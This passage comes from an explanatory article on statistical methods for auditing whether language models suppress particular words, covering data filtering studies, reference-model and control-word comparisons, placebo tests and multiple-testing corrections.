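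Comparing a single pair of models can also mislead, because even closely matched models can give ordinary words different probabilities. LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, has no connection with biological weapons. The unfiltered model got 47.1 per cent right and the strongly filtered one 47.3 per cent, but a model trained with the strong filter in the main stage and the weaker one in a short final stage got 54.1 per cent. Chance differences in training or the documents restored by the weaker filter could explain this, and one model of each kind isn't enough to tell which.

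### Training against a subject during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered text out of the training data and also trained models against some of the text they had removed. The models had between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters and were trained on educational web pages. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the documents that were most medical, which made up 20 per cent of the tokens.

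Every 50 training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5 per cent. An ordinary training step adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable, whereas gradient ascent makes it less probable. The method doesn't specify which tokens should gain the lost probability. The table gives the results for the largest models, as the increase in loss compared with a model trained on all the text. Loss here is based on the negative log-probability of the correct answer, so an increase means that the model finds the answer less likely:

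| Subject of the questions | Filter alone | Filter and gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.27 | 4.09 |
| Biology | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| General | 0.03 | 0.16 |

With the filter alone, the increase for biology was about a third of the increase for medicine. Gradient ascent more than tripled the increase for medicine but raised the increase for biology much less. An auditor who used biological terms as the ordinary words for comparison would therefore underestimate the effect on medical terms, especially with the filter alone.

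Spillover can be far worse without affecting general performance. In one of the smallest models, Glarou and Jaggi let the two kinds of training step share the optimiser's running statistics, which determine the size and direction of each update. Loss on biology abstracts then rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 with separate statistics. Loss on general text barely changed in either case.

For their main results, Longpre and colleagues counted toxic continuations, while EleutherAI and Glarou and Jaggi scored whole answers, which is closer to measuring the probabilities of individual words. But averaging over an answer can hide a large change in one word's probability. If the probability of one word in a ten-word answer falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and the others stay the same, average surprisal rises by only 0.33 bits per word. These experiments show that filtering changes what models can say about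 a subject, but they don't show by how many bits it suppresses a particular word.

### Testing an audit on a known difference

An auditor could measure this because EleutherAI published its models. They would choose terms from the filter's list, write sentences where those terms fit, and compare the terms' whole-word probabilities in the filtered and unfiltered models. The average difference, adjusted for how much the models differ on ordinary words, is the effect of the filter. This effect may be small for common terms such as "pathogen", because documents that contained only one listed term stayed in the data.

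An auditor can then use the pair to test whether an audit works without the unfiltered model. Suppose the filtered model assigns the listed terms a log probability 2.0 bits lower than the unfiltered model does. The auditor then compares the filtered model with Pythia-6.9B instead, which has the same architecture but was trained on different text. If the gap is now 2.9 bits, the audit has overestimated the filter's effect by 0.9 bits.

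Running the same audit on the unfiltered model would reveal this error, because that model would show a shortfall of 0.9 bits even though nobody had filtered its data for these terms. The two models' shortfalls must differ by exactly 2.0 bits because Pythia's probabilities cancel out, so the difference is not evidence that the audit works. A good correction would bring the unfiltered model's shortfall close to zero and the filtered model's close to 2.0 bits.

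The auditor could test human baselines in the same way, by collecting cloze answers to the sentences and fitting each model's curve for ordinary words separately. But most people would never supply a technical term from virology, so the auditor could use only the more familiar words on the list.

The published set allows two further checks. One of the filters removed only 0.94 per cent of the documents in the main stage, so a sound method should generally find smaller shortfalls in a model trained with it than in one trained with the strong filter. The set also includes a version of the unfiltered model that went through circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. An audit that finds shortfalls in that version has detected suppression but can't attribute it to a pretraining filter.

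An audit that works on biological terms may not work on slurs. EleutherAI also tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content. These were not consistently harder to turn to harmful uses than unfiltered models. EleutherAI's researchers suggest that filtering removes precise facts, which appear in few documents, more effectively than general tendencies such as toxicity. A pair of models trained with and without this kind of filtering would be a closer test for an audit of slurs.

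### When the models are unrelated

Most developers do not publish a version of their model trained on unfiltered text, so auditors compare models from different families, as the April audit did with Pythia. These models differ in several ways that can change a word's probability.

The first difference is the date of the models' training text. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested them on tasks from different years. Models did worse when the dates did not match, even after further training on text from the same period as the test. The effect was larger when the test was newer than the training text, but the 2022 models also did worse than earlier ones on material from the Obama years. Web pages collected in later years also scored slightly lower for toxicity, so offensive language may be rarer in a newer model's training text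 even if no filter was added.

An invented example shows how age alone could produce a shortfall. Suppose an older collection contains 1,000 sentences that begin "Ministers met in Brussels to discuss", and 200 of them continue with "Brexit". A newer collection keeps all of those and adds 3,000 more recent sentences, of which only 50 continue with "Brexit":

| Collection | Sentences with the opening | Continue with "Brexit" | Probability |
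|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 |
| Newer | 4,000 | 250 | 0.0625 |

A model that learned the newer collection perfectly would have a shortfall of 1.7 bits against one that learned the older collection, even though the newer collection contains more sentences about Brexit and nobody removed any. Adding a date to the sentence would reduce the problem, because both models could use it. Comparing "Brexit" with other news terms of the same age would also help.

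The mix of sources also differs. Code made up about 13 per cent of the Pile and 35 per cent of Beam's training text. The extra code should have little effect on how a model continues the opening of a news story, because programs seldom contain such openings. The balance between novels, newspapers and forums matters more, since the same opening can occur in all three.

Longpre and colleagues found that removing a single source from the Pile changed how often models produced toxic text, even without a toxicity filter. A model trained on the full collection produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 45.4 per cent of harmless prompts. The figure was 43.5 per cent without books and 49.4 per cent without Wikipedia, which made up only 2 per cent of the text.

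The difference in tokenisers may favour the newer model. Beam's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, about three times as many as Pythia's. A larger vocabulary can include more rare words as single tokens, which tends to raise their probability and could hide some suppression.

A larger or more accurate model can also give a word less probability because it makes better use of the context. Suppose a weak model gives a charged word a probability of 0.20 in every sentence of a certain type. A better model gives it 0.90 in the fifth of those sentences where the word is likely, and 0.025 in the rest. Both models give the word the same average probability, but an auditor who tested only the remaining sentences would find a shortfall of 3 bits in the better model. Choosing sentences from real text in which the charged word came next would reverse the bias, since the better model would give it more probability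 there.

Using several reference models would show how much the shortfall depends on the choice of reference model. But if they were all trained on similar web collections with similar filters, they could give the word similar probabilities that are all too low.

### Learning too little and holding back

nodja objected to the April audit that a model that gives a word a low probability may be correctly predicting its training text, in which the word was rare. If a word would have appeared 10 per cent of the time in some context, and filtering reduced that to 1 per cent, then 0.01 is the correct probability for the filtered text.

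The filter has still suppressed the word, but the model isn't avoiding something it had learned. This difference affects how the word can be recovered. When EleutherAI trained its models further on unrelated Wikipedia text, this quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, but the filtered models' scores on the biological questions did not improve. The version of Qwen without refusals could have a similar limitation, since a change that only stops a model refusing cannot teach it words that a filter removed from its training text.

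Training on relevant text is less useful for telling the two apart, because a quick recovery could follow either kind of intervention. Among Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, the filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. A filtered model that had also undergone a standard unlearning method after pretraining needed about 150,000.

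A filtered model can also use a word that appears in its prompt. EleutherAI's filtered models answered biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer. An audit sentence should therefore not mention the charged word, or a close variant, before the point where the auditor measures the word's probability.

### Whether unfiltered text is a neutral standard

"Unfiltered" usually means only that one particular filter is missing. EleutherAI's unfiltered model lacks the biological filter, but it was trained on a collection that other researchers had already selected. The C4 and Pile versions that Longpre and colleagues treated as complete had already passed through basic language and quality filters. The Pile's creators had also left out some possible sources as too toxic or explicit. Pythia may therefore give some charged words less probability than a model trained on a broader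 collection would, and the April audit would have missed that part of the suppression.

Using every page on the web would not give a neutral measure of what people write. Removing near-duplicates eliminated more than half of the English text that Reflection AI started with. If one advertisement appears on 10,000 pages, keeping every copy counts its wording 10,000 times. Removing the copies is also a choice about how much each text should count. Longpre and colleagues describe decisions about what to filter as normative, since each one deliberately changes the bias of the data.

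Censorship can also remove text before anyone collects it. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt searched Common Crawl, the web archive used to build many training collections, for 326 websites known to follow Chinese information controls, and found content from 325. A developer who used the archive without a political filter would therefore still be training on text that censors had shaped, although this result does not show how much of the archive comes from such sites.

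Ahmed and colleagues looked for the effect in popular chatbots by asking the same questions in Simplified Chinese characters, standard in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. When asked in Simplified characters about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China, ChatGPT mainly described their customs and mentioned some tension with Han Chinese people. When asked in Traditional characters, it accused the Chinese government of genocide. The researchers found evidence of censorship bias in every model they tested. Post-training could also differ between the scripts, so the answers alone don't prove that pretraining text was the cause.

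An auditor could adapt this design to single words by measuring the probability of a politically sensitive name in the same sentence written in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, using a base model to exclude the effects of post-training. The model's size, age and overall training mix would be the same in both measurements. The tokeniser might still split the characters differently, so the auditor would also need to test ordinary names to measure how much the scripts differ in general. The baseline would be what people write in Traditional Chinese, which reflects the interests and politics of Taiwan and Hong Kong as well as the weaker censorship there.

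## Comparing a charged word with a matched neutral word

Pairing each charged word with a control word is a simpler way to allow for general differences between a model and its baseline than fitting a curve to ordinary words. A control word is an ordinary word that resembles the charged word in everything except the reason for suspecting suppression. The comparison measures how much further the charged word falls below the baseline than its control word does. The April 2026 audit included no control words.

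### Why the probability of one word misleads

A sentence can be improbable because people seldom want to express its content or because its wording is unnatural. Linguists face the same problem when they use probabilities to test whether a model has learned grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate the two causes. When only one message is likely to lie behind a sentence, their framework reduces to

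p(sentence) ≈ p(message) × p(this form, given the message)

A model should give "He went to the store" more probability than "Cordelia went to the store", although both are grammatical, because few messages are about someone called Cordelia. The likelihood of the message can even outweigh grammaticality. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" more probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people write about one moon more often than several.

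If two sentences share a message, dividing one sentence's probability by the other's cancels the probability of the message, so the ratio reflects only the form. Hu and colleagues tested this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation generally weakened as their meanings moved apart. Models assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80 per cent of pairs.

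When the researchers pooled the sentences instead of pairing them, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75 per cent of the time. That is only five points lower than with pairs, but the scores that did best in the pooled test were corrected for length.

The argument only partly applies to word choice. Hu and colleagues count the choice between two grammatical wordings as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" are different messages. "Housewife" and "homemaker" would be different messages too, and the ratio of their probabilities would include how often writers prefer each one. Grammar also determines which of two sentences is correct, but no rule of the language determines how much likelier "housewife" should be than "homemaker". The auditor therefore needs the same ratio from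 a baseline for comparison.

### The difference between two differences

Suppose the audited model and the baseline give a charged word and its control these probabilities:

| | Charged word | Control word | Charged relative to control, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 0.01 | 0.08 | −3 |
| Baseline | 0.04 | 0.08 | −1 |

The charged word has lost 2 bits relative to its control:

relative shortfall = log2(charged ÷ control, in the baseline) − log2(charged ÷ control, in the model)

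The shortfall specific to the charged word is its total shortfall minus the control's. If the audited model had assigned the control a probability of only 0.04, the control's shortfall would have been 1 bit, leaving 1 bit specific to the charged word.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used it in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* to measure how well Pythia models memorise their training text. They recorded how much the log-probability of a batch of texts changed when a model trained on that batch, then subtracted the change over the same period for texts outside the training data.

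Their method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the training both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. This is a weaker assumption than the one a single comparison needs, that the groups were alike to begin with. In an audit, the charged word and its control can therefore have different probabilities, as long as the gap between them in bits would have been the same in the model and the baseline without suppression. The method also assumes that the training has no effect before it happens. For an audit, this means that the suspected cause has not already affected the baseline.

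Trends are not parallel if the audited model concentrates more probability on the words the baseline already favors, as often happens after post-training. Suppose both words can complete the same sentence, and the audited model's probabilities are the baseline probabilities squared and rescaled to sum to one. If the baseline gives the charged word 0.04 and the neutral word 0.08, their ratio falls from one-half to one-quarter, so the charged word appears to lose 1 bit without any suppression. If both words had started at 0.04, their ratio would have stayed at one. The auditor should therefore choose pairs with similar baseline probabilities, even though the formula doesn't require this.

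### Where the lost probability goes

In the example, the charged word's probability fell by 0.03, so other words in the same position must have gained that amount. If the control gained all of it, its probability would rise from 0.08 to 0.11. The gap in the audited model would then be −3.5 bits, and the estimate would be 2.5 bits instead of 2. A control should therefore not be a word that can replace the charged word, as "homemaker" can replace "housewife".

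Even an unrelated control gains probability if it could fill the same position as the charged word. If the 0.03 of probability spread over all the other words in proportion to their probabilities, each would gain only 0.04 bits. If a charged word fell from 0.80 to 0.20, however, the other words' total would rise from 0.20 to 0.80. A typical control would then gain 2 bits, doubling the estimate from 2 bits to 4. Giving the control its own sentence avoids this problem.

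*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of the same idea compete for a limited amount of probability in multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model also gives probability to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. The rarer wording can therefore score too low even when the model strongly favours the right idea.

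An auditor can use this competition to find out what replaced a charged word. Suppose the probability of "housewife" falls from 0.04 to 0.01. If "homemaker" and similar terms together gain 0.03, the model still refers to the same kind of person as often but uses a milder word. If those terms gain nothing, the probability has moved to words about a different subject.

An auditor's list of substitutes will seldom be complete because, as Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, researchers rarely know every synonym. The paper also shows that unlisted wordings can have at most the probability that the listed words leave over. If the list covers 0.90 of the probability, missing synonyms account for at most 0.10, but if it covers only 0.12, they could account for as much as 0.88. The limit is therefore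 useful only in sentences with few natural completions.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for competition by dividing an answer's probability by its probability after a neutral opening, such as "the answer is:". This correction gave the best or joint-best results on more than 60 per cent of their datasets for every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that the correction generally reduced accuracy in models that benefited from seeing the answer options.

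The correction has a worse fault for an audit, because it can cancel out the suppression. Suppose that, without suppression, a word has a probability of 0.04 in the test sentence and 0.0004 after a neutral opening. If suppression divides both by four, their ratio is still 100. The correction would reveal only suppression that is stronger in some contexts than in others.

Holtzman and colleagues also ran a more useful test, comparing two equally sensible endings to "The bar closed because". GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. When they put the reason first and measured the log-probability that the bar closed, it was about −12 for both reasons.

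An auditor could also put either the charged word or its neutral control in the opening and compare how well the model predicts the text that follows. If a filter removed most examples of the charged word from training, the model may predict the text after it poorly. If the model predicts that text well but rarely produces the word, it has learned how people use the word, so missing examples are a less likely cause.

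### Frequency, length and tokens

When linguists can't pair their sentences, they often correct for word frequency and length with a formula called the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR = (log-probability of the sentence − log-probability from token frequencies alone) ÷ number of tokens

The formula applies the same correction to every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, using 1,450 sentences that people had rated for acceptability. They multiplied the frequency term by a weight, added a constant for length, and fitted both the weight and the constant separately for each model.

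SLOR's weight of 1 on word frequency was too large for every model. The best weight fell from 0.89 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.65 for the largest, and from 0.74 to 0.61 for the OPT models. Larger models need less correction for word frequency because they predict rare words better from context. Dividing by the number of tokens also overcorrected for length. The fitted formula raised the correlation with people's ratings by up to 0.17.

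If a charged word is one-eighth as common as its control in general text, a difference of 3 bits, SLOR adds 3 bits to the charged word's relative score in every model. With the fitted weights, the correction would be 2.7 bits for the smallest Pythia model and 1.9 for the largest. Without a correction, the charged word's relative score would be about 0.7 bits higher in the largest model than in the smallest, just because the largest predicts rare words better. These weights come from whole sentences, so they are only a rough guide to single words. If the charged word and its control are equally common, the frequency term cancels whatever the weight.

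The auditor should measure word frequency in text that neither model produced. OPT's full training text was not available, so Tjuatja and colleagues estimated token frequencies from text generated by the largest OPT model in their study. That was reasonable for studying grammar but would be circular in an audit. A model that suppresses a word seldom writes it, so the word would look naturally rare, and correcting for its frequency would remove the evidence of suppression.

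The two words should also have the same number of tokens. Lesci and colleagues found that the advantage of being a single token grows during training. The gap in probability between a one-token control and a two-token slur could therefore differ between two models, even if they use the same tokeniser.

### Choosing words and sentences in advance

Medical researchers use similar comparisons called negative controls. *Objective study validity diagnostics* gives the example of a study comparing how two blood-pressure drugs affect heart attacks. The researchers could run the same analysis on ingrown nails, which neither drug should affect. If one drug appears to cause more of them, the analysis is biased.

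*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) says that a control can detect bias if the suspected cause does not affect it and it is open to the same biases as the result under study. Both conditions are hard to meet in an audit. A polite word for the same group is close in meaning to a slur but may gain the probability the slur loses, while a milder insult may be suppressed too. An unrelated word such as "cauliflower" avoids both problems but appears in very different kinds of text. For "deportation", a reasonable compromise might be "litigation", another formal legal noun. It could not replace "deportation", and nobody has an obvious reason to suppress it.

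The auditor should explain each choice, which medical researchers seldom do. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, of which only 4.3 per cent gave a reason for expecting the control to share the biases of the main comparison.

Before scoring anything, the auditor should fix the word pairs, the sentences, the baseline and the result that would count as no suppression, such as an average relative shortfall below 0.5 bits. Otherwise, the auditor could easily drop an inconvenient control or rewrite a sentence that gave a disappointing result.

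Both kinds of word should also pass the same selection test. Keeping only sentences in which the reference model gives the charged word a probability of at least 0.10 inflates the baseline, just as choosing words by their cloze counts does. Selecting the control sentences by the same rule should inflate the neutral words' baseline by a similar amount, so most of the error will cancel. If the auditor picks the controls by hand, the error may affect only the charged words and look like suppression.

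### A placebo test

A single control doesn't show how much the comparison varies by chance. To measure that, the auditor can put many ordinary words through the whole procedure as if they were charged, giving each its own control and sentences. One reader of the April audit suggested foods, which would be a good start. If these placebo words have an average relative shortfall well above zero, the method is biased. Their spread shows how large a result has to be before chance is an unlikely explanation.

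Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, give the standard formula for turning such a comparison into a p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of placebo words with a shortfall at least as large) ÷ (1 + number of placebo words)

If a charged word has a relative shortfall of 2 bits and 9 of 999 placebo words have shortfalls at least as large, its p-value is 0.01. The formula assumes that an unsuppressed charged word would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. A placebo list made up only of foods might not meet this assumption, because food words are more common than most slurs and their scores may vary less. The placebo list should therefore include rare words, names and technical terms in similar proportions to the charged list. Placebo words should also be tested in the same number of sentences as charged words, since an average over four sentences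 varies less than a single result.

Testing many words creates another problem. If the auditor tested all 1,177 words from the April audit at the 5 per cent level and none were suppressed, about 59 would still appear to be. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the words the auditor reports. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit:

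limit for the k-th smallest p-value = 0.05 × k ÷ number of words tested

The auditor then reports every word up to the last one that meets its limit. For example, suppose five words have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, and limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third word is the last to meet its limit, so the auditor reports the first three words.

This requires a large placebo set. With 99 placebo words, no p-value can be below 0.01, so an auditor testing 1,177 charged words could not report any of them unless at least 236 qualified together. With 999 placebo words, at least 24 would have to qualify. Deng and Fu show that adding a random fraction to each rank can remove this restriction while keeping the test valid, but they conclude that it is not generally a substitute for a larger set.

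The charged words also share one placebo set, so the tests are not independent. Bates, Candès and colleagues proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works, but only on average over the placebo sets an auditor might have drawn. If the words in one set happen to vary unusually little, too many charged words will look suppressed. They also developed stricter p-values that protect against most unlucky sets but can miss more real effects.

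They warn against Fisher's method, a common way to combine many p-values into one test of a whole category. When there are three times as many test words as placebo words, it gives a false alarm about 20 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent. The auditor could instead shuffle the labels "charged" and "placebo" many times and count how often the difference between the group averages is at least as large as the real one.

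An auditor can also use the placebo words to estimate how much suppression the audit would miss. Bots and colleagues describe modifying negative controls to create artificial effects of known size. Similarly, an auditor could subtract 2 bits from each placebo word's log-probability in the audited model and count how many the test detects. If the placebo scores follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, a test at the 5 per cent level would detect about 80 per cent of these words. At the 0.5 per cent level, which the correction for multiple tests might require, it would detect about 47 per cent.

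### Using other baselines

The calculation needs only the baseline's gap between the two words, so it is the same for every baseline. With a reference model, the gap is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the words' probabilities. With cloze norms, the shares of people who wrote each word replace the probabilities. If 4 of 100 people wrote the charged word in its sentence and 8 of 100 wrote the control word in another, the gap is −1 bit, as in the original example. With so few answers, the estimated relative shortfall of 2 bits would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 3.7 bits.

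With reading times, the gap in bits is the difference in milliseconds divided by the time each bit adds. If each bit adds 3 ms and the audited model's gap is 3 bits, people should take 9 ms longer to read the charged word. If they take only 3 ms longer, the missing 6 ms corresponds to a relative shortfall of 2 bits.

The choice of baseline determines which errors a well-matched control can remove:

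| Baseline | Errors that largely cancel | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze norms | Models' general tendency to give people's answers too little probability | Reluctance to write charged words; sampling error |
| Reading times | Readers' overall speed; effects of word length and frequency | Extra attention to charged words; noise in the times |
| The model's own base model | General effects of post-training on ordinary words | Suppression that began in pretraining |
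| An unrelated model | General differences in size, tokeniser and training text | Different coverage of the charged subject; suppression in the reference model |

Most of the remaining errors affect the charged word but not its control, so better matching can't remove them.
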